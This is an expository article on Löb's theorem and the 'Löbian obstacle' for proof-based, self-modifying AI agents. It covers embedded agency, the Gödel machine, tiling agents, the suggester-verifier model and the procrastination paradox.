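# Löb's theorem and self-trust in agents that reason about their own physical environment

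## Löb's theorem and the agent inside the world it reasons about

Löb's theorem is a result of mathematical logic that limits what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. The German mathematician Martin Löb published it in 1955 in answer to a question about arithmetic, but it also bears on agents that choose actions by proving what those actions will bring about. If such an agent is part of the physical world it reasons about, its own computations are among the events it has to predict. With a complete description of that world, the agent can in principle prove the outcome of any finite stretch of events, but it cannot prove that its own proofs are always right.

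### Outside the environment and inside it

Most formal theories of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pixels, and he never has to think about himself because nothing in the game can alter him. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no such function to give inputs to, because which action she takes is itself a fact about the environment. Since she takes only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

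Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on. According to Demski and Garrabrant, such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

The best-known mathematical model of an agent outside its environment is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the true world contains a second AIXI, that world falls outside the class the first AIXI considers, and theorems that assume the true world is in the class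 no longer apply. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) moves the agent inside its environment in two steps. The first puts the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then read and rewrite both, while an external device still does the agent's computing. The second removes the device, so the environment computes the agent. One of their examples is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent and has no special status. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) similarly starts from an environment that is a computation and simulates the agent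 through its state changes.

Orseau and Ring noticed that an embedded agent performs a self-referential computation whenever it works out the consequences of its own actions. Their framework avoids this difficulty by scoring every possible starting program on how well it does in the environment. The best agent is the one with the highest score, however it handles self-reference. The score determines which agent a designer should build, but not how that agent should reason once it is running. Logic describes fairly exactly what is possible for an agent that reasons by proof.

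### A physical world written as axioms

A theory, T, is a set of axioms with rules of proof. Here T is always strong enough for basic arithmetic, and a program can check whether a text is a proof in T. To prove anything about a physical world, an agent needs a theory that also has axioms about that world. The simplest case is a fully known, deterministic and closed world, in which each state fixes the next and nothing enters from outside. The physical axioms then state the laws, the starting state and the agent's own code.

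Orseau and Ring use John Conway's Game of Life as an example of such a world. It is an unbounded grid of cells, each live or dead, that all update together in discrete steps. Under its laws, a live cell with two or three live neighbours among the eight around it stays live, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The starting state is a finite list of the cells that are live at step 0. Orseau and Ring's agent is a block of cells in the grid, so the starting state already includes its code. It is often easier to write the code as a separate program and add an axiom that ties the program's output to the grid, for example "the agent outputs LEFT if and only if cell c is live at step 500".

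Here is a short proof in such a theory. Suppose that at step 0 exactly three cells are live, side by side in a horizontal row. The middle one has two live neighbours, so it stays live. Each end cell has only one, so it dies. The cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so they become live. No other cell has three live neighbours. So at step 1 the live cells form a vertical column of three. The same argument turned on its side shows that they form the original row again at step 2. Each line of the proof follows from the laws and the starting state by arithmetic and logic alone.

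This works for every machine whose rules the agent knows. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* considers the relation that holds when a program halts with a certain output after a certain number of steps. A computer can decide any instance of this relation by running the program for that many steps. Any relation that a computer can decide is representable in T, which means that T proves each true instance and refutes each false one.

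All such proofs guarantee their conclusions only if the axioms are true. If the real grid has another live cell just beside the row, the proof above is still valid but its conclusion is false. The online essay *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* describes a car that picks its route by searching for proofs. The car's model of the world enters the search only as starting assumptions, which cannot be checked by logic alone.

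A reader of that essay objected that nothing can contain a perfect model of itself and still have room for anything else, since a brain that modelled each of its atoms would need all its atoms to do so. The reply in the same discussion was that predicting a digital computer does not require tracking its atoms, and that a program can carry its own source code in a string. Programs can reconstruct their own text through a technique called quining, which Demski and Garrabrant use to let the code of an agent and the code of its universe refer to each other. The reply seems right for the Game of Life, because the laws and the starting state can be short even though the history they generate has no end.

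An agent can have the description and still know little of what follows from it. If it tried to predict its own decision by simulating every step of its deliberation, it would have to finish the simulation before the deliberation, even though the simulation is part of the deliberation. It needs general statements that cover many computations, so that it doesn't have to run each one. The most useful would be that its own proofs never lead to a false conclusion.

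### Provability inside the theory

To express such a statement, T needs a way to refer to its own proofs, which Kurt Gödel supplied in 1931. Every formula and every sequence of formulas gets a code number, so "n codes a proof of φ" becomes a relation between numbers. A computer can decide that relation, so T can represent it. The provability box, □φ, abbreviates the sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of φ". When more than one theory is involved, a subscript on the box shows which theory the proof is in.

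T proves that a number n does not code a proof of φ whenever that is true, but it does not always prove that φ has no proof at all when that is true, because no finite check covers all the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes this difference by calling the proof relation strongly representable and provability only weakly representable.

Three facts about the box carry nearly all of what follows. Logicians call them the derivability conditions.

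- D1: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has some code number n, and T can verify that n codes a proof of φ, so T proves that such a number exists. D2 holds because appending a proof of φ to a proof of φ → ψ, then adding ψ as the last line, gives a proof of ψ, and T can carry out this reasoning about code numbers. D3 is D1 formalized inside T, which means T itself proves that if φ has a proof, then so does the statement that φ is provable. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that showing this takes about a dozen pages of detailed work. All three conditions hold for Peano Arithmetic, which consists of the standard axioms for addition and multiplication together with mathematical induction.

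A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. No single sentence of T can express this, because T has no formula that defines truth for its own sentences, as Alfred Tarski showed. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, the collection of all sentences of the form

□φ → φ

with one instance for each sentence φ. Let ⊥ stand for a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1. The instance for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, "no proof of a contradiction exists". So the schema includes the claim that T is consistent.

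Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of that instance, since it states that if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥. Gödel's argument uses a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent T does not prove G. D1 to D3 allow this reasoning to be formalized in T, so T proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and hence G, so it would be inconsistent.

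If T is consistent, it cannot prove of any sentence φ that φ has no proof in T. A contradiction in T would yield a proof of every sentence, so "φ has no proof in T" implies that T is consistent. If T proved that φ has no proof, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot do.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem extends Gödel's result from one instance of the soundness schema to all of them. It states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves every implication whose conclusion is φ. T therefore proves exactly those instances in which φ is already a theorem, and they add nothing to what T can prove.

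The theorem grew out of a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952, which was whether a sentence H is provable in T if T proves H ↔ □H. By Löb's theorem it is, because T proves □H → H. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general form of the result to his paper's anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

The proof has an informal counterpart, Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then, by the content of S, if S is true, Santa Claus exists. We supposed that S is true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But that conditional is S. So S is true without any supposition, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

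Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". It needs a self-referential sentence, one that is provably equivalent to a claim about its own provability. Gödel's technique produces one for any such claim. The equivalence guarantees that both sides have the same truth value, but not the same meaning, and the informal gloss that a sentence "says of itself" that it is provable is only a memory aid.

Suppose, then, that T proves □φ → φ for some φ. Let L be a sentence for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). T proves each of these lines:

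1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. L → (□L → φ), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 4 by D2.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the assumption.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

By line 7, the argument has shown that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ, whatever φ is. The assumption is first used at line 8, where it turns "φ is provable" into φ. Line 9 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so T proves L, and the rest follows as in the Santa Claus argument.

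Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ = ⊥. If a theory proves □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses its own consistency, then it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but not φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent. It proves ¬□φ, "T does not prove φ", and arithmetic suffices to show that this is equivalent to the consistency of T + ¬φ. So T + ¬φ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This is a contradiction, so T must prove φ.

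The Santa Claus argument leads to an absurdity because it assumes that every sentence is equivalent to the claim that it is true, and no consistent theory of arithmetic has a predicate for which it proves all those equivalences. Löb's proof gives a theorem because it assumes only one direction of the equivalence, for one sentence. Graham Priest, in *Inference* (2021), compares the two derivations and finds the same logical steps in both. He also finds it odd that T fails to prove most instances of □φ → φ, even though they are all true if its axioms are sound, since whatever T proves is then true.

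The result depends on how the theory expresses provability. J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code number. In a consistent theory, this variant has the same theorems as the ordinary provability predicate. Yet T can prove that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense, because his predicate does not satisfy all the derivability conditions. This is a poor solution for an agent, because proving "consistency" in Rosser's sense shows little more than that a proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes early in the list of proofs.

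Löb's theorem also holds inside the theory, where it takes the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Adding this principle to ordinary propositional logic, the rule D1 and D2 gives the system GL, named after Gödel and Löb, in which D3 is derivable. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves exactly what Peano Arithmetic can prove about its own provability in this notation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains. A computer can decide whether a given formula is a theorem of GL.

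### Particular facts and the general claim

Suppose the agent's world contains a machine that tests each number 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn to see whether it codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, the agent's own theory. If the machine finds such a proof, it switches on a lamp. The agent's physical axioms include a description of the machine's design. Those axioms are part of T, so the machine's program has to refer to a theory that describes the machine, which the self-reference technique makes possible. Suppose also that T is consistent, so the lamp stays dark.

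The agent can prove that the lamp is dark after the first million tests by working through each test on paper and finding that it ends in "no". The same method works for a billion tests, or any other specific number. But the agent cannot prove that the lamp never lights. Given the axioms about the machine, that statement is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so a proof of it would be a proof in T that T is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the arithmetical core of this example, the formula "x does not code a proof of ⊥", to show that a theory may prove every instance of a statement without proving the generalization.

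The agent can prove some claims about infinitely many steps, so generality alone is not the obstacle. For example, it can prove by induction that the row of three cells in the Game of Life returns at every even step, because the row is there at step 0 and, if it is there at one even step, it is there at the next. The agent has no such induction to show that the lamp never lights. If T is consistent, then T with the added axiom "the lamp lights at some step" is consistent too, even though this extended theory refutes "the lamp lights at step n" for each n one can write down. The axioms of T do not exclude structures with further elements that come after all the ordinary numbers, and in any structure that satisfies the extended theory, the lamp lights at one of those elements.

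The same distinction applies to the agent's reliance on proofs. For any particular number n and sentence φ, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code such a proof, T proves φ, and if it does not, T proves that the if-clause is false. So the agent can accept any proof it has checked without using the soundness schema, because the checked proof already makes φ a theorem. T also proves "if φ has a proof with a code number below one billion, then φ", though the obvious way to prove it is to go through the candidates. Löb's theorem applies only when the bound is removed and the premise becomes "some number codes a proof of φ".

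An agent may prove □φ without having found a proof of φ. If T is sound, a proof of φ exists, and an exhaustive search will eventually find it. An outside observer who trusts that T is sound can conclude φ at once. The agent must wait for the search to find the proof, because T does not let it infer φ from □φ.

An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would offer no reassurance. But a proof-based agent would want the soundness schema for a different purpose, as a premise in proofs about computations it has not yet run. The lack of this premise becomes the Löbian obstacle when the agent has to approve a successor that will act on proofs of its own. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) names Löb's theorem as the source of the trouble in early work on such agents.

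The agent also cannot adopt the premise as an axiom. Adding "T is consistent" to T gives a stronger theory that cannot prove its own consistency. Self-reference makes it easy to construct an axiom stating that the enlarged theory, including the axiom itself, is consistent, but the resulting theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Material implication

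The arrow in all these formulas is material implication, the logician's "if p then q". Its truth depends only on the truth values of its two parts:

| p | q | p → q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The sentence p → q is equivalent to "not p, or q". It is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false, even if p and q are unrelated. In ordinary speech, "if" usually suggests that the two parts are connected, and a reader of *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* suspected that much of the discussion of Löb's theorem and agents rests on confusing these two meanings of "if".

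A theory with axioms for physics and arithmetic has no separate symbol for causation. An agent that compares its options by proof therefore writes "going left gets me there by noon" as "the agent goes left → the agent arrives by noon". Using material implication in place of causation allows spurious proofs. A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action leads to a bad result, but its conclusion holds only because finding the proof stops the agent from taking that action.

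## An agent that must approve its successor by proof

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, bases it on Gödel's self-reference technique, which lets the program prove theorems about its own code. Many useful rewrites would produce a program that also acts on proofs, so the machine must decide how far to trust proofs it has not seen.

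### The Gödel machine

The machine's computer runs in discrete steps. At each step, its whole memory is a string of bits that includes the software. The software starts with two parts, a problem solver that interacts with the environment and a proof searcher. The environment returns inputs and rewards, and the machine's utility at any moment is its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

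The proof searcher works from axioms about the machine's own situation:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- Initial-state axioms give the contents of the memory at step 1, including the text of the software.
- Environment axioms state what the designer knows about how the environment responds to the machine's outputs. They may describe it completely or only limit it to a class of probability distributions.
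- Reward and utility axioms state what each event costs or earns and which total the machine should maximise.
- Axioms of arithmetic and probability theory let the searcher calculate with all of these.

Quining lets the initial-state axioms describe the proof searcher's own code, so the searcher can prove theorems about itself. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording the contents of part of the memory at a given time. The last option is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output.

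The search succeeds when it reaches a target theorem. For a candidate program and a time t, this is the inequality

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

where u is the expected utility from time t on. The time t lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t has not yet passed when the machine finishes the proof, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the candidate, which may rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

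The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the machine would do if it kept its present software, including any better rewrite it would find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that waiting for a better candidate is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls this result the global optimality theorem, and he proves it on the assumption that the machine's axioms are consistent. The inequality also protects the machine's goals, because the machine can adopt a new utility function only after proving that the change scores well by its present one.

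Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that there are infinitely many such improvements, even for a very simple measure of quality. They score a program 1 if it halts on a fixed input with output 1, and 0 otherwise. A replacement is an improvement if it scores 1 and the present program scores 0. A computer can list everything that a fixed proof system proves, but no computer can list all the programs that score 0, because some run forever with no sign that they will. A proof checker that accepts only real improvements must therefore miss infinitely many.

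### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that in practice nobody can prove the benefit of most changes to an AI system, so their self-modifying coding agent tests each change instead. After 80 rounds, its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent rewrote the tools and working methods around a language model but did not change the model itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

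A test with a time limit does not measure what a program would do after the limit. Moser and colleagues use this to construct a chain of programs in which each new program scores higher than the last but is worse. Suppose there are six tasks. The starting program solves all six, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Its replacement solves one task quickly, four slowly and one not at all, so it scores 1 although it solves only five. After two more such replacements, the program scores 3 and solves only three tasks.

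Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave another reason to prefer proofs when he presented Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Some changes could ruin an agent, for instance by altering how it represents its goals, and the risk accumulates if the agent relies on tests to approve them. If each change has an independent 1% chance of ruining the agent, the agent has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. Proofs add no separate risk at each step, because their conclusions are true if the axioms are. The remaining risk is that an axiom is false, which could spoil every change that relies on it.

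In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the accumulated risk without proofs. They set one error budget for the whole series of changes, and each change must pass a statistical test that uses part of it. An agent could allow a 0.5% chance of error for the first change, 0.25% for the second, and half as much each time after that, for a total of 1%. If the tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below that total. This answers part of Yudkowsky's argument, but later changes need more and more evidence, and the limit covers only what the tests measure.

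### A parent and its successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied when an agent that relies on proofs can approve the construction of another agent like itself. They called this ability tiling, because the design then repeats without end, like tiles on a floor. Their basic model is simpler than the Gödel machine because the agent has a goal that it either achieves or does not, instead of a utility to maximise.

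A parent, A1, is considering whether to build a successor, A0. Both reason in the same theory T. Let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved". For each action b open to A0, let b̄ be the sentence "A0 performs b". The successor follows this criterion of action:

A0 performs b only if it has proved b̄ → G in T.

The parent follows the same criterion. Building A0 is one of its possible actions, so if ā is the sentence "A1 builds A0", the parent must prove ā → G before it starts building.

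Suppose the goal G is for two registers to hold numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12, and each of A0's possible actions is to write a pair of whole numbers to them. If b is "write 2 and 6", A0 can prove b̄ → G by arithmetic, since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. The criterion then allows A0 to take action b.

Suppose also that A1 can see from A0's code that A0 will write some pair. A1 might then try to approve A0 as follows, where lines 2 to 4 are about every action b:

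1. ā → A0 performs some action, from A0's code.
2. b̄ → □(b̄ → G), from A0's criterion of action.
3. □(b̄ → G) → (b̄ → G), from the reliability of proofs in T.
4. b̄ → G, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ā → G, from lines 1 and 4.

Line 2 holds because A0 acts only on proofs, so if it performs b, a proof of b̄ → G exists. Line 3 goes from the existence of that proof to the truth of b̄ → G. The other lines require only facts about A0's code and ordinary logic.

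### Actions the parent cannot predict

In the register example, A1 could avoid line 3 by solving the puzzle itself. It would find that 2 and 6 work, trace A0's program to confirm that A0 will write them, and so prove ā → G. But then it would have little need for A0. A successor is most useful when it finds answers the parent does not have, or acts in circumstances the parent has not met. Even a parent as capable as its successor may be unable to work through every case. If the successor will make 20 yes-or-no observations before it acts, there are more than a million possible sequences.

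The Vingean principle is that an agent should approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting minds greater than one's own. The online article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that its moves would tend towards winning.

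In a formal proof, the principle means that the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every action b" or "there is an action b". For example, A1 may use the premise "whatever pair A0 writes, A0 will have proved that the pair meets the goal", but its argument should not depend on "A0 will write 2 and 6".

The same need arises for an agent that never builds anything. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter remarked that any agent that takes in information is constantly changing itself. Another gave the example of an agent deciding whether to gather more evidence. It has a reason to do so if it believes its later self will use the evidence to make better decisions, even though it cannot yet know what those decisions will be.

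### The step that Löb's theorem blocks

Line 3 consists of instances of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance for an action b only if it also proves b̄ → G, which is line 4 for that action. So T proves line 3 only when A1 can reach line 4 without it.

The numbers 3 and 5 multiply to 15, so for the action "write 3 and 5", line 4 is equivalent to "A0 does not write 3 and 5". A1 could try to prove this by arguing that A0 writes a pair only after proving that the pair meets the goal, and that what A0 proves is true. But the second premise is the soundness of T, which A1 cannot assume when it reasons in T. A1 can still trace A0's search step by step and see that it ends with 2 and 6, but under the Vingean principle it should do without such detailed predictions.

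This is the Löbian obstacle. A1 can check any proof that A0 gives it, but it lacks a general premise that covers the proofs it will never check. The obstacle does not depend on any flaw in A0, which may be an exact copy of A1.

A human designer who believes that T is sound can follow lines 1 to 5 and approve A0, but this belief is an assumption beyond the axioms of T. A parent could do the same if its theory were stronger than its successor's.

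### A weaker theory for each successor

Let A0 reason in a theory T₀, and let A1 reason in T₁, which consists of T₀ together with the soundness schema for T₀. Line 3 then reads

□₀(b̄ → G) → (b̄ → G)

where the subscript shows that the proof is in T₀. This is now one of A1's axioms, so A1 can complete the argument and approve A0. Löb's theorem does not block the step, because the theory that proves the implication differs from the theory inside the box.

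But A0 cannot repeat the argument for a successor that also reasons in T₀. To allow one more approval, the designer has to start the sequence from a theory one level higher. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and form each theory Tₙ₊₁ by adding the soundness schema for Tₙ. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀ and can approve no more successors by this method.

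The limit applies even to an agent that keeps its code unchanged, because Fallenstein and Soares's model treats this as a rewrite into an identical agent. An agent that reasons in T₇ cannot use this argument to justify reasoning in T₇ for another step, because it would have to prove in T₇ that T₇ is sound.

An agent whose theory combines the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and all the rest can trust every theory in the tower, so it can choose a successor in T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and gain a million more rewrites. But it has to choose a particular level, and only finitely many rewrites can follow. Each rewrite also reduces what the agent can prove. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but T₀ does not, so a successor that is faster or better informed than its parent would still be unable to prove some things that the parent could. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory and see more promise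 in a sequence of theories that Fallenstein published in 2013, which avoids the descent for certain kinds of statement.

### The suggester-verifier model

A1 and A0 have only a goal that they achieve or fail to achieve, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe their own extension to probabilities and expected utility as very crude. Fallenstein and Soares's model uses expected utility from the start, and it separates the part of the agent that has ideas from the part that checks them. It contains a fallback policy f, which gives a default action f(o) for each observation o. A program called the suggester looks for something better. It returns either an error or an action a together with a proof in T of

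EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

where EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default action.

This arrangement lets the designer use a suggester that nobody fully trusts. A bad suggester can make the agent miss opportunities, but it cannot make it do worse than the fallback policy, as long as the theorems of T are true. The fallback policy can be as simple as "do nothing".

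Now suppose that action a replaces the agent with a successor of the same design, with its own theory T′, suggester and fallback policy f′. The successor will make an observation o′ and take an action, written π′(o′). Let p(o′) be the probability of that observation. There is also a probability p* that the successor does not get as far as observing and acting in the normal way, for example because something in the environment interferes with its computer, and u* is the utility in that case. EU′ is expected utility as it stands at the successor's turn. The agent can prove that a is at least as good as its own default action if T proves three conditions:

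1. EU(o, a) = p* · u* + Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))
2. p* · u* + Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))
3. □φ(n) → φ(n), for every formula φ and every number n, where the box refers to proofs in T′

The sums run over all observations the successor might make. Conditions 1 and 2 concern the environment. Condition 1 is that a installs the successor, so that the value of a depends on what the successor then does. Condition 2 is that a successor that always followed its new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old default action. Condition 3, the soundness schema for the successor's theory, concerns only the logic.

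The proof has three steps. From the successor's code, T proves that for every observation the successor either takes its default action or has a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good. Condition 3 turns the existence of that proof into the fact that the chosen action is at least as good. So for every o′,

EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).

Condition 1 therefore implies that the value of a is at least the left-hand side of condition 2, which is at least the value of the old default action.

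Suppose that the old default action is worth 0.5. The successor will make one of two observations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and with probability 0.1 it will fail to run properly, which is worth 0. If the successor's new fallback policy is worth 0.6 after either observation, following it in both cases is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The agent does not know what the successor will do, but if it can prove that the successor will do no worse than the fallback policy, it can prove that building the successor is worth at least 0.54, more than the 0.5 from the old default action.

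If T and T′ are the same theory, condition 3 can hold only if T is unreasonable. By Löb's theorem, T would prove the conclusion of every instance of the condition, including "every action a′ is at least as good as f′(o′)" for every observation o′, which would make the new fallback policy the worst one available. In almost any real situation some actions are worse than doing nothing, so a sound theory does not prove this. If the designer adds condition 3 to T as an axiom about T itself, the theory becomes inconsistent. An agent using this theory could also put off a task forever while proving that it will be done, which is called the procrastination paradox.

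Conditions 1 and 2 are demanding too, because the agent has to prove them about a world that contains it. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that an agent can do this in environments with the right structure. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables each variable depends on. For causal graphs with a specific structure, Soares repeats the proof with simpler conditions. The proof still needs the logical condition, which no choice of environment can supply.

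### The Gödel machine again

The suggester-verifier model is very close to a Gödel machine if its fallback policy is to keep running unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Gödel machine also faces the Löbian obstacle. It cannot prove that a successor Gödel machine with the same axioms will accept only good rewrites. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but a mathematician makes that assumption from outside the machine, and the machine itself cannot prove it.

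To prove that switching is better than not switching, the machine also needs an upper limit on what it would achieve by keeping its present software. It cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule out that its verifier would accept a proof of anything. Such a verifier might happen to accept the best possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares infer that the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than keeping its present software.

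That inference does not seem to hold in every case. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its starting software would first spend a long time on preparations that earn nothing. The machine can prove that it should interrupt the preparations and press the lever, because it can calculate the loss from a definite number of wasted steps and no later policy could earn more than the maximum. The new program also need not search for proofs, so the machine can predict the program's behaviour directly. The obstacle affects rewrites whose value depends on future reasoning, including those that would let the machine continue to improve itself.

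### A separate safety proof for each change

One objection is that software engineers already prove particular programs safe, so the agent could require a separate safety proof for each proposed change. No method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but the agent can limit itself to changes that are easy to verify. For example, it might divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and overestimate which groups can lead to which others. Checking that a new program never leads to a forbidden group is then a finite task. The agent would reject some safe changes because it could not prove them safe, but that seems a small loss.

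However, A1 already requires a proof before each change, and the Löbian obstacle arises when it tries to meet that requirement. Löb's theorem blocks a particular kind of argument about successors that act on proofs, and an agent that improves itself repeatedly is likely to need such arguments. Moser and colleagues describe a different difficulty. They show that every proof checker misses some improvements, but an agent might never need those improvements.

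A designer who relies on this safety rule believes the first agent is safe because it makes only changes it has proved safe. That belief assumes that whatever the agent proves is true. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, the agent needs to assume the same about the successor's proofs. Checking each program in detail works when someone can follow what the program does, for instance by showing that a counter falls on every pass through a loop until the loop ends. This method is much harder to extend to a millionth successor that will run on hardware nobody has invented yet, so the first agent would have to argue that each successor is safe because a safe predecessor approved it.

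The objection is more successful for small changes. Suppose an agent wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It can prove by ordinary means that both routines return the same list for every input. If speed affects nothing else, the new agent will behave exactly as the old one would have. The agent can therefore approve the change without any premise about soundness, provided it only has to show that the change doesn't make things worse. Approval is harder if it must prove that its successor will never do harm, because the proof would have to cover every change the successor might later make. The seriousness of the obstacle in practice depends a good deal on which of these the agent has to show.

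Critics have also pointed out that people do not seem to run into Löb's theorem when they trust their own future judgement. Perhaps an agent that reasoned more like a person could change itself safely. The usual reply is that ordinary human reasoning avoids the theorem because it does not consist of formal proofs, and for the same reason it does not give the confidence an agent would need over a very long series of changes. Fallenstein and Soares add that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but a natural one for reasoning about source code. They expect agents to use it when they need high confidence in a property of a successor's code.

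A commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that the model was relevant, since one could also represent a self-improving AI as a national economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard question has to begin with an attempt at a formal model, because people can then say exactly what the model fails to do. He cited AIXI, which had earlier helped its critics state their objections precisely. In the original post, he had written that a description of a chess program that plays perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but that a person who could not give even that description would not understand the problem. He also acknowledged there that the paper was far from how a realistic AI would work. These arguments justify studying the model, but they do not show how often a real system would meet the obstacle.

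A stronger theorem prover would make a better suggester and could verify more changes directly, but it would not remove the obstacle. In the cases where A1 needs line 3 of its argument, T contains no proof of that line.

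## The button that is never pressed

A theory that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent, so a designer cannot safely remove the Löbian obstacle by adding the missing premise, that whatever the successor proves is true, to the theory the agent and successor share. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the reasoning this premise would permit: the successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so the successor's is too. Fallenstein and Soares show with a simple example how the premise can lead an agent to an obviously bad decision.

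An agent wants to press a button at some point, no matter when. At each of infinitely many steps, it can press the button or wait. There is no penalty for waiting, and waiting changes nothing, so at the next step the agent has the same code and faces the same choice.

The agent considers what will happen if it waits. At the next step it will either press the button or wait again. If it presses, it achieves its goal. If it waits again, it will have found an argument that it will still press the button later, and it trusts its own arguments. The agent concludes that it will press the button eventually in either case, so it can safely wait now. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

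This is the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares compare the agent to a person who always plans to do a task later. A reader of the online post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compared the argument to a recursion with no base case. At each step the agent leaves the task to the next step, so it never carries the task out.

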